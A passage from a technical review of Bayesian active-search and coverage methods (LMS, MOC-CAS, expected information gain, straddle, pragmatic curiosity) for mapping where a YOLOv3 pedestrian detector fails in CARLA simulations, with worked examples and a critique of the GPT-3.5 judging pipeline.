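LMS left the smallest gap over outcomes on every problem, though on the fusion coils it beat Bayesian optimisation by less than 2%, which may be chance with ten trials. The engineering task is the clearest evidence that coverage over conditions differs from coverage over outcomes. ECI found 45 designs that met the thresholds and random search found only five, but ECI left a larger gap over outcomes. The comparison does not report spread over conditions, where ECI should do best.

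In another experiment, Lee and colleagues shrank the region of suitable parameters while keeping the target set the same size. LMS still found varied outcomes in S, but random search could not. This suggests that LMS may help test detectors that fail only in narrow bands of conditions, although the functions in the experiment were smooth and had only two parameters.

### How MOC-CAS chooses a test

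The algorithm of Siam and colleagues, MOC-CAS (multi-objective coverage via constraint active search), also measures coverage over outcomes, but it scores a candidate by volume instead of probability. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each score.
2. Make an optimistic prediction for each score, Uᵢ(x) = μᵢ(x) + √b · σᵢ(x), where b sets the amount of optimism. In a search for failures, "optimistic" means assuming that the detector does badly.
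3. Apply a feasibility gate. The candidate gets zero unless every Uᵢ(x) reaches its failure threshold λᵢ.
4. Draw a ball of radius δ around U(x), the point formed by these predictions, and measure its new volume inside the target set, Vol( (B_δ(U(x)) ∩ S) \ B_δ(Y) ). Here B_δ(Y) is the union of the balls around all earlier outcomes Y.
5. Run the candidate with the largest new volume. If several tie, choose the one whose predicted outcome is farthest from the earlier outcomes.

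LMS and MOC-CAS can select different tests to run next. Suppose the only score is the miss rate, the threshold is 0.5, δ is 0.05, and one earlier test had a miss rate of 0.85. Two candidate tests remain, and MOC-CAS adds two standard deviations (b = 4) to each one's predicted miss rate.

| Candidate | Predicted miss rate | Chance of failure | LMS | Optimistic miss rate | New length in MOC-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
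| P | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 99.9% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

LMS picks Q because P has a 34% chance of landing too close to the earlier outcome. MOC-CAS picks P because it uses only the optimistic outcome, 1.00, which is far from 0.85. Half of P's new length lies above 1, but a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Siam and colleagues define S by lower thresholds alone, so a tester who uses rates should add an upper limit of 1. In this example, the limit would leave P and Q tied at 0.05, and the tie-break would still choose P.

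The gate also admits candidates on which the detector is unlikely to fail. A candidate with a predicted miss rate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an optimistic rate of 0.6 and is admitted, though its chance of failure is only 7%. This helps the search explore uncertain conditions, but it also leads to more tests that the detector passes.

### Smoothing the score

The volume in step 4 has sharp edges, which makes it hard to maximise with gradient methods. Siam and colleagues therefore replace the ball with a Gaussian bump, the thresholds with gradual ones, and the union of earlier balls with a sum of bumps. For m scores, the result is

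α(x) = V · p(U) · n(U)

p(U) = ∏ Φ( (Uᵢ − λᵢ) / s )

n(U) = 1 − Σⱼ c · exp( −‖U − yⱼ‖² / 4δ² ), with c = (4πδ²)^(−m/2).

V is the volume of a ball, s sets how gradual the thresholds are, and n is the uncovered share. The strict gate disappears because p already gives low values to candidates below the thresholds.

The sum in n represents the covered share, so it should never exceed 1, but the published formula doesn't ensure this. With two scores and δ = 0.05, c is about 32, so repeating an earlier outcome gives n = −31. A single earlier outcome makes n negative for every prediction within 0.19 of it, even though the original balls stop overlapping at 0.10. With five scores, n is negative within 0.29. The smoothed search therefore spaces its outcomes more widely than δ suggests. Where n is negative, a candidate further below the thresholds also gets a higher score, because a smaller p makes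 the product less negative. The error is small for well-separated outcomes, as Siam and colleagues argue, but outcomes have to move closer together as a search fills S. Capping the sum at 1 would remove the negative values.

### Tests on drug candidates

Siam and colleagues tested MOC-CAS on drug candidates, not on detectors. They used four protein targets, one from the virus that causes COVID-19 and three related to cancer, with a pool of a million molecules for each. Every molecule had five scores: fit to the protein, solubility, ease of synthesis, general likeness to a drug, and similarity to the best-fitting molecules. About 30% of the pool met the thresholds. In four trials, each method started with the same 20 random molecules and chose 200 more.

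MOC-CAS had the lowest fill distance and found the most suitable molecules on all four targets, though one-step active search came close on the virus target. To find 50 suitable molecules for the cancer target 6T2W, MOC-CAS tested 75 on average, one-step active search 100, a method that clusters predicted outcomes 153, and random search 171. The straddle heuristic had not found 50 after testing 220.

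These results are good evidence that MOC-CAS finds suitable molecules quickly, but weaker evidence for measuring coverage over outcomes. Siam and colleagues criticise coverage over molecules but did not include ECI in their comparison. They ran only four trials, and a target that 30% of candidates meet is much easier to find than a rare failure. Even at the largest radius they tried, 0.10, 220 five-dimensional balls fill only about 1% of the metric space, if each score runs from 0 to 1. That radius gave slightly better spread and more suitable molecules than 0.035 or 0.05.

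### What changes with a detector

A detector's miss rate may stay at its maximum of 1 over a wide range of conditions. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian while the sun is below 6 degrees, and its miss rate then falls steadily to 0.2 at 8 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the failure region runs from 0 to 7.25 degrees. Five tests with δ = 0.05 can cover every failing miss rate from 0.5 to 1, and all five can lie between 6.1 and 7.2 degrees. The search would then locate the edge of the region precisely but run no tests below 6 degrees. A search over conditions would spread its tests over the whole range but could place only one or two near the edge.

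Outcome coverage also treats different failures as the same when the scores leave out the cause, as with A and B. Separate scores for misses due to distance and misses due to poor light would tell them apart, with A at (0, 0.95) and B at (0.95, 0), but a target set that requires both scores to be high would exclude both tests. The tester must also think of each cause beforehand, and these two scores would not reveal a third, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), choosing tests by how a trained control policy behaved, instead of by the inputs alone, revealed more faults and more varied ones. However, the paper describes the choice of behaviour measures as the most decisive setting, which supports this concern.

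Scaling is as much a problem for outcomes as for conditions, because a miss rate and a position error in metres have no natural common scale. For parameters, the tester at least sets the ranges before the search. When Lee and colleagues stretched one of two outcomes by factors of 5 and 10, LMS searched mostly along the stretched one. They recommend rescaling each outcome to the range observed so far, which restored an even spread. However, this rescaling changes the meaning of δ during the search. If position errors so far run from 0 to 2 metres, a δ of 0.1 equals 0.2 metres. One error of 10 metres raises it to 1 metre, and outcomes that had counted as different become redundant.

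### Tracking both spaces

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that neither inputs nor outcomes are enough to measure coverage. With the same road and traffic, a car may crash if it accelerates and pass safely if it changes lane. Two similar crashes may also arise differently, one while the car was accelerating and the other while it was slowing down. Their method, Causal-Fuzzer, rewards new combinations of scene, action and violation. On Baidu's Apollo driving software, it found 98.4 distinct violations on average, against 42.4 for the best competitor. Some advantage was likely, because the method searches for the same kind of variety that this count measures. It also reached its first critical scenario after 32.1 tests instead of 71.5, a result that depends less on this overlap. The experiment tested a whole driving system,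 not a detector alone.

Lee and colleagues left a search for diversity in both spaces to future work. *BEACON* suggests a simple way to build one, by adding known input quantities to the list of outcomes before measuring distance. For a detector, the tester could add sun altitude and pedestrian distance to the miss rate. The tester could instead call two tests redundant only if their conditions are within r and their outcomes within δ. All four tests in the opening table would then count as distinct.

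This stricter rule needs more tests. In the sun example, with r equal to half a degree, covering the failing conditions takes 8 tests and covering the failing miss rates takes 5. Covering both takes 11, of which 6 lie below 6 degrees and 5 near the edge. A tester who can run only 8 must either leave gaps in the dark range or locate the edge less precisely. Combining both distances into one number doesn't avoid the choice, because the tester must decide how many degrees of sun count as much as a change of 0.1 in the miss rate.

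## What does an information-seeking design do, and can it be joined to coverage?

ECI and LMS can leave part of the parameter space untested for a long time if the surrogate wrongly predicts no failures there. One remedy, from the older statistical field of experimental design, is to choose each test for what the tester expects to learn from it, whether or not the detector fails.

### Expected information gain

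Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. Let θ be whatever the tester wants to learn, and H[θ | D] its entropy given the results D so far. The expected information gain (EIG) of a test at x is the expected drop in that entropy:

EIG(x) = H[θ | D] − E( H[θ | D, x, y] ).

The expectation averages over the outcomes y that the surrogate predicts at x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss yields 0.69 nats. EIG equals the mutual information I(θ; y) between θ and y. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can calculate how much information θ would give about y, which is easier than calculating how much y would give about θ.

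Suppose θ is the whole function f from test conditions to a score, and the surrogate is a Gaussian process. A normal distribution has an entropy of ½ log(2πe · variance). Before the test, the predicted outcome has variance σ²(x) + σₙ², where σₙ² is the variance of the noise. For someone who knew f, only the noise would remain. The difference between the two entropies is

EIG(x) = ½ log( 2πe(σ²(x) + σₙ²) ) − ½ log( 2πe σₙ² ) = ½ log( 1 + σ²(x)/σₙ² ).

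For example, suppose the surrogate's standard deviation is 0.3 at every condition before any test, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. Testing any condition would then yield 1.15 nats of information. After one test, repeating it would yield only 0.32 nats. Testing a condition whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first one's would yield 0.79 nats, and testing one with a correlation of 0.1 would still yield about 1.15.

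### Why the design spreads over the whole space

These figures are the same whether the detector found every pedestrian in that first test or missed them all. The formula contains only variances, which do not depend on the results when the kernel is fixed and the noise is constant. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes how a search can use this property to choose a whole batch of tests before running any of them, by updating the variance after each choice. By the same logic, a tester who uses EIG alone could list every test in advance.

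The condition with the highest EIG is the one with the highest variance, so each new test lands far from the earlier ones, whether or not those found failures. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, note that a search metric based only on the covariance would eventually sample the space uniformly. If failures fill 2% of the parameter space, about 2 tests in 100 will find one, the same share as in random search. Even spacing still improves the surrogate overall, because it avoids near-identical tests and large gaps.

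In practice, the results have some influence on where later tests go, because many programs refit the kernel during the search. If the miss rate changes quickly with sun altitude and slowly with braking distance, the refitted length scale for sun altitude will be shorter, and later tests will lie closer together in that direction. The closer spacing applies across the whole parameter space, though, including the parts where the detector works well.

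An information-seeking design can respond to failures if θ is narrower than the whole function. Li and colleagues list several acquisition functions with such a θ, for example the location of the function's maximum. For mapping failures, an obvious choice of θ is the boundary of the failure region.

### Searching for the boundary

*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) points out that learning such a boundary is a different objective from learning all the function's values or finding its maximum. The best-known method is the straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005. It scores a candidate by

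1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − λ|,

where λ is the failure threshold. The score is high when the prediction is uncertain or close to the threshold. It is negative when λ lies outside the 95% interval around the prediction, which means that the surrogate already places x on one side of the boundary with some confidence. The table compares the rule with EIG for three invented candidates, with λ = 0.5 and a noise of 0.1.

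| Candidate | Predicted miss rate | Chance of failure | EIG (nats) | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in a failure region | 0.90 ± 0.10 | over 99.9% | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Near the region's edge | 0.55 ± 0.10 | 69% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Unexplored | 0.20 ± 0.30 | 16% | 1.15 | 0.29 |

Both rules pick the unexplored candidate first. EIG then rates the other two equally, while the straddle rule picks the one at the edge and leaves the near-certain failure untested.

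Level set estimation, a method from 2013, works in a similar way but keeps a running interval for every condition. After each test it intersects the new interval with the old one, so the interval can never widen. It next tests the condition whose interval extends furthest on both sides of the threshold. Its theoretical guarantee requires a weight on σ(x) larger than 1.96. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this weight, which comes to about 6.3 by the hundredth test with 1,000 candidates.

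This weight strongly affects the search. Inatsu and colleagues ran 20 tests on a function with two peaks above the threshold. With a weight of 1, the search tested only points whose predicted value was near the threshold. With a weight of 10, it spaced its tests almost evenly, much like EIG. They suggest drawing the weight at random before each test, with an average of about 1.25. This avoided both extremes and still comes with a guarantee.

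The boundary of the failure region is the most useful part of the map for an engineer who has to decide in which light to restrict the car. If the detector fails everywhere inside a closed boundary, a few interior tests are enough to confirm it. Mullins and colleagues built their test-planning tool on this idea. It multiplies the slope of the predicted score by the score's variance, each raised to an adjustable power. On test functions with known boundaries, the tool placed nearly all its tests close to them. It covered almost all of the boundary with less than half the tests an evenly spread random design needed.

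However, a boundary search finds few of the severe failures and the clearest examples for retraining, which lie in the interior of the failure region. A boundary search also depends on a smooth score. If the miss rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 as soon as a parked van hides the pedestrian, no condition has a miss rate of exactly 0.5, so the level set is empty even though the failure region has a sharp edge. Betti and colleagues explain that a smooth Gaussian process tends to blur such a jump and misplace the edge. They instead label each test as pass or fail and fit the dividing surface directly.

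### From expected free energy to pragmatic curiosity

Pragmatic curiosity, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps EIG for the whole function and adds a second term for the value of the outcome. They derive it from active inference, a theory that neuroscientists developed to explain how organisms both pursue goals and reduce their uncertainty. The derivation has five steps:

1. Write the tester's goal as a probability distribution p(y), which gives high probability to the outcomes the tester wants. For a failure search, those are new failures.
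2. Measure how far an outcome falls short by its surprisal, −log p(y). An outcome with a preferred probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with 0.01 has 4.6.
3. Bring in the unknown θ and the surrogate's current belief about it, q(θ). By Jensen's inequality, the surprisal is never larger than F = −E[ log( p(y, θ)/q(θ) ) ], with θ drawn from q. This upper bound is the variational free energy.
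4. Before a test, y is unknown, so average over the outcomes that the surrogate predicts at x. The result is the expected free energy, G(x) = −E[ log p(θ | x, y) − log q(θ) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ].
5. Make two replacements. The true posterior p(θ | x, y) is unavailable, so use the surrogate's own posterior, which turns the first term into minus the EIG. In the second term, replace the true outcome distribution p(y | x) with the preferred distribution p(y).

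This leaves

G(x) = −I(θ; y) − E[ log p(y) ],

and the search runs the test with the lowest G. The last replacement is a choice that Li and colleagues make so that the formula includes the goal. It doesn't follow from the inequality in step 3. The derivation therefore explains why the two terms appear side by side, but does not prove that adding them is the best way to choose tests.

To use the formula, the tester needs a preferred distribution. Li and colleagues build it from an energy function h(y), which measures how much an outcome falls short of the goal (its regret), through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics: p(y) is proportional to exp(−h(y)/β). The temperature β sets how strong the preference is. If one outcome has a regret of 0 and another a regret of 1, the first is about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.1 but only 1.1 times as probable at β = 10. Substituting this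 into G, dropping a constant and multiplying by −β gives the rule for pragmatic curiosity, which is to maximise

α(x) = β · I(θ; y) − E[ h(y) ].

Li and colleagues call β the degree of curiosity. At β = 0 the search depends only on regret, and as β grows it approaches pure EIG.

### The compression lemma

If θ is the whole function f, the information term refers to infinitely many unknown values. Li and colleagues prove a lemma that reduces it to one:

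I(f; y) = I(f(x); y).

This is because the result y of a test at x depends on f only through f(x), so once f(x) is known, the rest of the function gives no more information about y. The term therefore equals the formula above, ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²), which a computer can evaluate almost instantly for thousands of candidates. With two scores and two independent Gaussian processes, the total gain is the sum of the two gains.

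The lemma also shows a limitation of the information term, which ignores how much a test improves predictions at other conditions. Suppose two candidates each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One candidate is isolated, while the other has ten neighbours whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with its own. Testing the second would make the surrogate more accurate at eleven conditions, yet both tests would give 1.15 nats of information. A later version of the paper uses the total drop in variance over all candidates as the information term in its search experiments on drug molecules, superconductors and photographs of cables. By that measure, the isolated candidate scores 0.08 and the other 0.60.

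### Adding coverage

For a failure search, Li and colleagues define regret as the volume of the target set S that remains uncovered after the test. Since the volume of S is constant, the rule becomes

α(x) = β · I(f(x); y) + E[ Vol( B_δ(Y ∪ {y}) ∩ S ) ],

where B_δ(Y ∪ {y}) is again the union of the balls of radius δ around all outcomes, including the new one. The search estimates the second term from sampled outcomes, as LMS does, but averages the volume they would cover.

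The second term measures coverage over outcomes, as LMS and MOC-CAS do. For coverage over test conditions, Li and colleagues rely on the information term, but it spreads tests over the whole parameter space, not just the failure region. In the previous section's sun example, the detector failed from 0 to 7.25 degrees, and five tests could cover every failing miss rate. After those five tests, the second term is the same for every candidate, so EIG alone determines which test is chosen. If the search then spreads its tests evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, only about 8% will fall in the failing range.

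β determines which term dominates. In the next example, the only score is the miss rate, S runs from 0.5 to 1, and δ and the noise are both 0.1. The example ignores overlap with earlier outcomes to keep the arithmetic short.

| Candidate | Predicted miss rate | Information (nats) | Expected new length | α at β = 0.01 | α at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely failure | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.247 |
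| Unexplored | 0.20 ± 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.609 |

At β = 0.01 the search tests the likely failure, and at β = 0.5 the unexplored condition. The choice switches at about 0.15.

That figure applies only to this example, because the two terms have different units. Information is in nats, while the coverage term is a length for one score and an area for two. β converts one into the other. If the tester recorded the miss rate in percent, the information would stay the same, since the surrogate's variance and the noise would grow together. But the new lengths would be 100 times larger, so the switch would come at 15 instead of 0.15. With two scores in percent, the areas would be 10,000 times larger. The figure also depends on the assumed noise, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the difference in information between the two candidates from 1.04 to 0.33 nats.

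Li and colleagues used β = 20 in their detector experiment, which the next section describes. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, one new ball covers at most 0.031 of the metric space. At β = 20, a difference of 0.0016 nats between two candidates would outweigh that gain in coverage.

### How much curiosity is enough?

A companion paper by Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), *Curiosity is Knowledge*, gives a lower limit for β. They call curiosity sufficient if, before every test,

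β ≥ min over x of E[ h(y) ] / I(θ; y).

In other words, at least one candidate must have a score α of zero or more. The chosen test then also scores at least zero, so its expected regret is at most β times its expected information. The tester can't gain more information in total than the initial uncertainty H₀, so the total regret is at most β times H₀.

Their first theorem turns this into a statement about learning. It assumes that θ has separate possible values, such as a list of candidate causes, and that H₀ is finite. It also assumes that at each chosen test the wrong values predict, on average, a regret at least A higher than the true value does. Under these conditions, the expected probability on wrong values falls to ε within

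T ≥ β_max · H₀ / (A · ε)

tests, where β_max is the largest β used. With 400 equally likely values (H₀ = 5.99 nats), β_max = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 480 tests, more than one for each possible value. The theorem refers to the probability after the last test, but the proof limits only the average over all T steps. It therefore shows that the probability gets that low at some point, not that it stays there.

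Li and colleagues checked the pattern in a small simulation with six possible states and four actions, only one of which distinguished the states. The belief converged on the true state when β was large enough, and learning stalled when A was negative.

The assumption about A is hard to meet in a failure search. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that the detector will fail at x, it also predicts new coverage there and therefore a lower regret than the truth would give, which pushes A below zero. A failure search tends to favor such candidates, especially when β is small.

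A second theorem applies to Gaussian processes. With high probability, the total regret R_T after T tests satisfies

R_T ≤ β_max ρ_T + L(√ζ_T + √(2/π)) √(C T ρ_T) + Σ B_t.

Here ρ_T is the most information that T tests could yield, L is how steeply the true regret changes with the outcome, ζ_T depends on the confidence required, and C depends on the noise. B_t is the largest gap between the energy function h at test t and the true regret. For common smooth kernels, ρ_T grows much more slowly than T, so the average regret per test tends to zero if β stays bounded and the gaps B_t shrink to zero. In experiments with a constant gap, total regret kept growing roughly linearly.

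Coverage doesn't fit this theorem easily, because the theorem compares h with one fixed regret function, while in a coverage search an outcome loses value once it has been covered. The condition on β also becomes harder to satisfy over time. Suppose a tenth of the metric space is failing outcomes that no test will soon cover, and the most informative candidate left would yield 0.005 nats of information. Then β must be at least 20, and it must keep rising as the information runs out. So neither theorem guarantees that a search with a fixed β will cover a detector's failures. Li and colleagues describe the guarantees as possibly conservative and leave open the question of tighter schedules for β.

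### A schedule for β

For manual tuning, the companion paper advises starting with a moderate β, raising it if the information term is consistently small, and stopping when the estimation error no longer falls. A tester looking for unknown failures has no such error to track, and trying several values requires extra tests.

The later version of *Pragmatic Curiosity* instead recalculates β before each test, as the product of two factors. The first is an estimate of how much regret corresponds to one nat, taken as a quantile of that ratio across the current candidates (by default the 75th percentile). The second rises with the surrogate's remaining uncertainty, and a setting called the gain controls how strongly. For a Gaussian process, the remaining uncertainty is the average variance as a share of its value before testing. The schedule then keeps β between 0.001 and 10.

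The first factor largely solves the problem of units, because converting a score to percent scales regret and β by the same proportion. But the two limits on β stay fixed, so β may remain at 10 throughout a search with large volumes. The upper limit can also keep β below the level that sufficient curiosity requires.

Li and colleagues tested the schedule on three simulated tasks in which sensors measure a chemical plume, with eight measurements per run and 20 runs per method. The first task was to locate the source and send a response team. The second added places where an error causes a larger loss, and the third was to choose which two of six possible leaks to repair. Among the fixed β values 0, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, the best was 0.1 in the first task, 0 in the second and 5 in the third. In the first two tasks, β = 5 gave the same reported results as EIG alone, because expected losses averaged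 less than 0.06 and the information term outweighed them. In the third task, a missed leak caused a loss of between 5 and 180.

In the first task, the schedule reduced the average expected loss to 0.0072, compared with 0.0133 for β = 5. But 5 was a poor value for that task. The worst fixed value did 81% worse than the best, which suggests that β = 0.1 scored about 0.0073, almost the same as the schedule. In the leak task, β = 5 had a slightly lower loss than the schedule (14.9 against 16.4), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The schedule probably helps mainly by saving the tester from finding a good constant.

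It still needs some tuning. Of 27 combinations of quantile and gain across the three tasks, 12 came within 5% of the best combination for their task, compared with 3 of 15 fixed values. The fixed values covered a much wider range, though, which makes them look more sensitive. The choice of quantile changed the loss by less than 3%, but a badly chosen gain raised it by up to 68%.

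## What happened when the combined method was tried on an object detector?

Li and colleagues tried pragmatic curiosity on a detector in the first version of their paper, from February 2026. On the smallest of three target sets, it covered nearly 10% more than the best of three other methods. They ran each method only four times, and what the 10% means depends on how the experiment turned camera images into scores.

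### From camera images to two scores

The experiment uses the CARLA scene from the first section, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the lead car while the test car follows. Li and colleagues took the scene from a public test environment and generated its variations with Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes. They rescaled the three inputs (the two braking thresholds and the sun's altitude) to between 0 and 1. A larger braking threshold makes a car brake earlier, which probably keeps the camera further from other objects. The sun never drops below the horizon, so the search could not find failures at night.

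Each test runs for 60 simulation steps and yields one camera image every ten steps. A chain of three models turns the six images into scores:

1. YOLOv3 lists the objects it detects in an image.
2. GiT, a model that writes captions for images, describes the image. The caption serves as the "reason" for any miss.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, receives the list, the caption and a description of what the image should contain: two vehicles and a person. It never receives the image itself.
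4. GPT-3.5 returns a code. A 4 means that YOLOv3 found everything, 1 means a miss due to bad light, 2 a miss due to distance, 3 a miss due to both, and 0 a miss for some other reason.
5. Each code becomes two yes/no verdicts, one for distance and one for light. The average of each verdict over the six images is a score.

If the lead car hides the pedestrian, the correct code is 0, and missing the pedestrian adds nothing to either score. The comparison in step 3 checks only the names of objects, not whether boxes overlap, so if YOLOv3 misses a car but wrongly reports one on an empty stretch of road, the list looks complete.

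### How few outcomes count as failures

An average of six yes/no verdicts can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth. Two such scores give 49 possible outcomes, and only four of them lie in the smallest target set.

This count assumes one GPT-3.5 query per image. That is the most natural reading, because the paper describes six queries per evaluation, and an evaluation is one complete simulation. But the paper also mentions combining verdicts from "all 6 runs", which could mean six queries per image. Each score would then average 36 verdicts and could take 37 values. The table shows the number of outcomes in each target set under both readings.

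| Threshold for both scores | Outcomes with 6 verdicts | Outcomes with 36 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 49 | 1,089 of 1,369 |
| 0.5 | 16 of 49 | 361 of 1,369 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 49 | 64 of 1,369 |

The published formula for the scores divides the sum of the verdicts by T, which the paper sets to 60, the number of simulation steps. With one verdict for each of the six images, no score could then exceed 0.1, and the two smaller target sets would be empty. T must therefore be the number of images in this formula.

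The smallest target set also requires at least four of the six images to show both kinds of failure and receive code 3, because at least five must show a distance failure and at least five a light failure. Under the prompt, distance counts as a cause only if the caption contains the phrase "far away". At least four of GiT's captions must therefore contain this phrase and also mention the poor light. At a threshold of 0.5, no image has to show both failures, because three images could show distance failures and the other three light failures.

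### The comparison with other methods

Li and colleagues compared pragmatic curiosity with random search, a greedy method and a method they call EIG. The greedy method picks the test with the largest expected new coverage in metric space, which is the same as pragmatic curiosity with β = 0. They measured coverage in both spaces as the volume of the balls around the tested outcomes and around the tested conditions.

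The paper reports that pragmatic curiosity balanced the two kinds of coverage well and helped most on the smaller target sets. The text gives a figure for only one comparison, a lead of nearly 10% on the smallest set. A revised version describes this lead as nearly 10 percentage points of the target set. The wording matters because if the best baseline covered 40% of the set, a lead of 10% would mean 44% coverage, while a lead of 10 points would mean 50%.

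The combined method plausibly has a greater advantage over the greedy method on small target sets. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.2 for both scores at some candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that both scores reach 0.1 is 48%, but the chance that both reach 0.8 is about 2 in a million. The greedy method estimates new coverage from sampled outcomes, so for the smallest set nearly all its estimates would be zero until a test lands close to the set, leaving it no basis for choosing between candidates. The combined method's information term still distinguishes them and directs the search to untested places.

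Four runs are too few to establish a lead of this size, though. If both methods vary equally between runs, a 10-point difference is significant at the 5% level only when the standard deviation is below about 6 points. A standard deviation that low is unlikely because there are few possible outcomes. With six verdicts per score and δ = 0.1, for example, a single test with the outcome (5/6, 5/6) covers 39% of the smallest target set. If pragmatic curiosity reached that outcome in one of its four runs, the best baseline never did, and the two were otherwise equal, their averages would differ by 9.7 points. The settings listed for this task do not include δ, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller. With 36 verdicts per score, outcomes would lie closer together and one lucky test would usually count for less.

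The paper's measure of coverage over test conditions includes the balls around all tests, whether or not the detector failed. Fifty well-spaced tests with a radius of 0.1 would cover up to 21% of the parameter space even if YOLOv3 never missed an object. The measure therefore shows how widely a search spread its tests, but not how much of the failure region F it covered. Because there are only three inputs, a grid of ten values per input would take 1,000 tests and give a rough picture of F to check each method against.

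### Did the experiment include ECI?

The first version describes its third baseline as "EIG by maximizing coverage volume in parameter space", but these are two different rules. EIG, as defined in the previous section, picks the condition with the most uncertain score. Maximising coverage volume means picking any condition whose ball does not overlap earlier ones, so many conditions can tie.

In the revised version, the greedy baseline becomes "ECI-y" and the EIG baseline becomes "ECI-x", both adapted from Malkomes and colleagues. The number of runs and the reported lead haven't changed, so these are probably the same experiments with the baselines renamed. The original ECI weights each part of a candidate's ball by its probability of failure. Li and colleagues describe ECI-x only as a method that prioritises coverage in parameter space. If it leaves out the failure probability, it is closer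 to an evenly spaced design than to ECI, and the experiment doesn't show whether pragmatic curiosity would beat the original ECI.

The latest version of the paper, which was reviewed on OpenReview, replaces the CARLA scene with other search tasks, so all the evidence on a detector comes from the earlier versions.

### What β = 20 implies

Li and colleagues set β to 20 for the detector, twice the upper limit of their later schedule. They used β = 1 in their three experiments on unknown preferences.

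If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the program measures volume in the same units, this is an extremely high value. As the previous section calculated for δ = 0.1, a difference of 0.0016 nats then outweighs the coverage of a new ball. With that section's example values (a standard deviation of 0.3 for the surrogate and 0.1 for the noise), a candidate loses 0.002 nats if its two scores have a correlation of 0.05 with those of one earlier test. With the squared-exponential kernel, tests almost two and a half length scales apart have that correlation.

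On these assumptions, pragmatic curiosity would choose almost the same tests as EIG alone, and the detector's failures would hardly affect the search. If it beat the other methods, that would mostly be because it spaced its tests evenly, so the result would not show that combining information with coverage helps. Even spacing can still be a sensible way to search for a small failure region that nobody has located yet.

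The program may also have used different units. If it estimates volume by counting sampled points and does not convert the count to an area, one new ball could add hundreds to the coverage term instead of a few hundredths. That term would then dominate even at β = 20. Repeating the experiment with several values of β would test whether the combination matters. If a middle value covered more of the target set than either β = 0 or a very large β, the improvement would come from the combination itself.

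In their companion theory paper, Li and colleagues warn that too much curiosity can cause unnecessary exploration and regret. In a failure search, this would mean running tests in conditions where the detector clearly works, just to measure its scores there more precisely. The revised version of the CARLA experiment keeps β fixed, so there is no evidence yet on how the schedule would perform with a detector.

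### How reliable was the judge?

Li and colleagues describe the language model as a subjective evaluator that is not a core part of their method. The acquisition function doesn't depend on this particular evaluator, since it works with any scores, but a different evaluator could lead to a different failure region for the same detector. In their account of the experiment, they don't compare GPT-3.5's judgments with human labels.

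Occasional errors by the judge would make the smallest target set harder to reach. Suppose all six images of a test really show both kinds of failure, and the judge recognises each kind in each image 90% of the time, independently. The test then has a 78% chance of landing in the smallest set. At 80% accuracy, the chance drops to 43%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because six images of one scene look alike and will often receive similar captions. If GiT describes a dark street as "a city street" in one caption, it may do so in all six, and the search would then record a score of 0 for light even though the detector fails badly there.

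The captions are also weak evidence of why YOLOv3 missed an object, because they describe only what is visible in the image. If an image shows a dark street with a car far away, and YOLOv3 misses a pedestrian nearby, the caption may lead GPT-3.5 to attribute the miss to distance. Under the prompt, GPT-3.5 should count bad light only if at least one object went undetected strictly because of it, but GPT-3.5 can't determine this from a caption.

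The prompt is least suited to the worst failures, in which the detector finds nothing. According to the prompt, YOLOv3's list should contain at least one of the expected objects, but in these cases the list is empty. GPT-3.5 may well have handled such images inconsistently, and they are more likely in poor light, which the search was designed to find.

A simulator allows better ways to score these images. CARLA records the position of every object, so a program could find the misses by comparing the detector's boxes with those positions, without a language model. To identify the cause, the tester could run the same scene again with the sun higher and everything else fixed. If the detector then detects the pedestrian, poor light contributed to the miss. Moving the pedestrian closer would similarly test the effect of distance. This takes one or two extra simulations for each failing test, which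 adds little computation when failures are rare.

Checking the existing judge would also take little time. A search of 100 tests produces 600 images, which one person could label in 100 minutes at ten seconds per image. Comparing these labels with the codes from GPT-3.5 would show how far to trust the scores, especially for code 3.

### How old is the detector?

YOLOv3 dates from 2018. Newer detectors probably fail under different conditions, so knowing when YOLOv3 failed is of little use to engineers who work with them. However, some later models, including YOLOv8, still perform badly in poor light.

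The comparison between search methods depends less on the detector's age. If a newer detector fails in fewer conditions, its failure region is smaller and harder to find, and Li and colleagues report the greatest advantage for small regions. However, they made the region smaller by raising the thresholds for the same detector and scene. A better detector might also fail in many small, separate ranges of conditions instead of one broad dark range, and a surrogate that works for YOLOv3 might miss them.

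### Experts as judges

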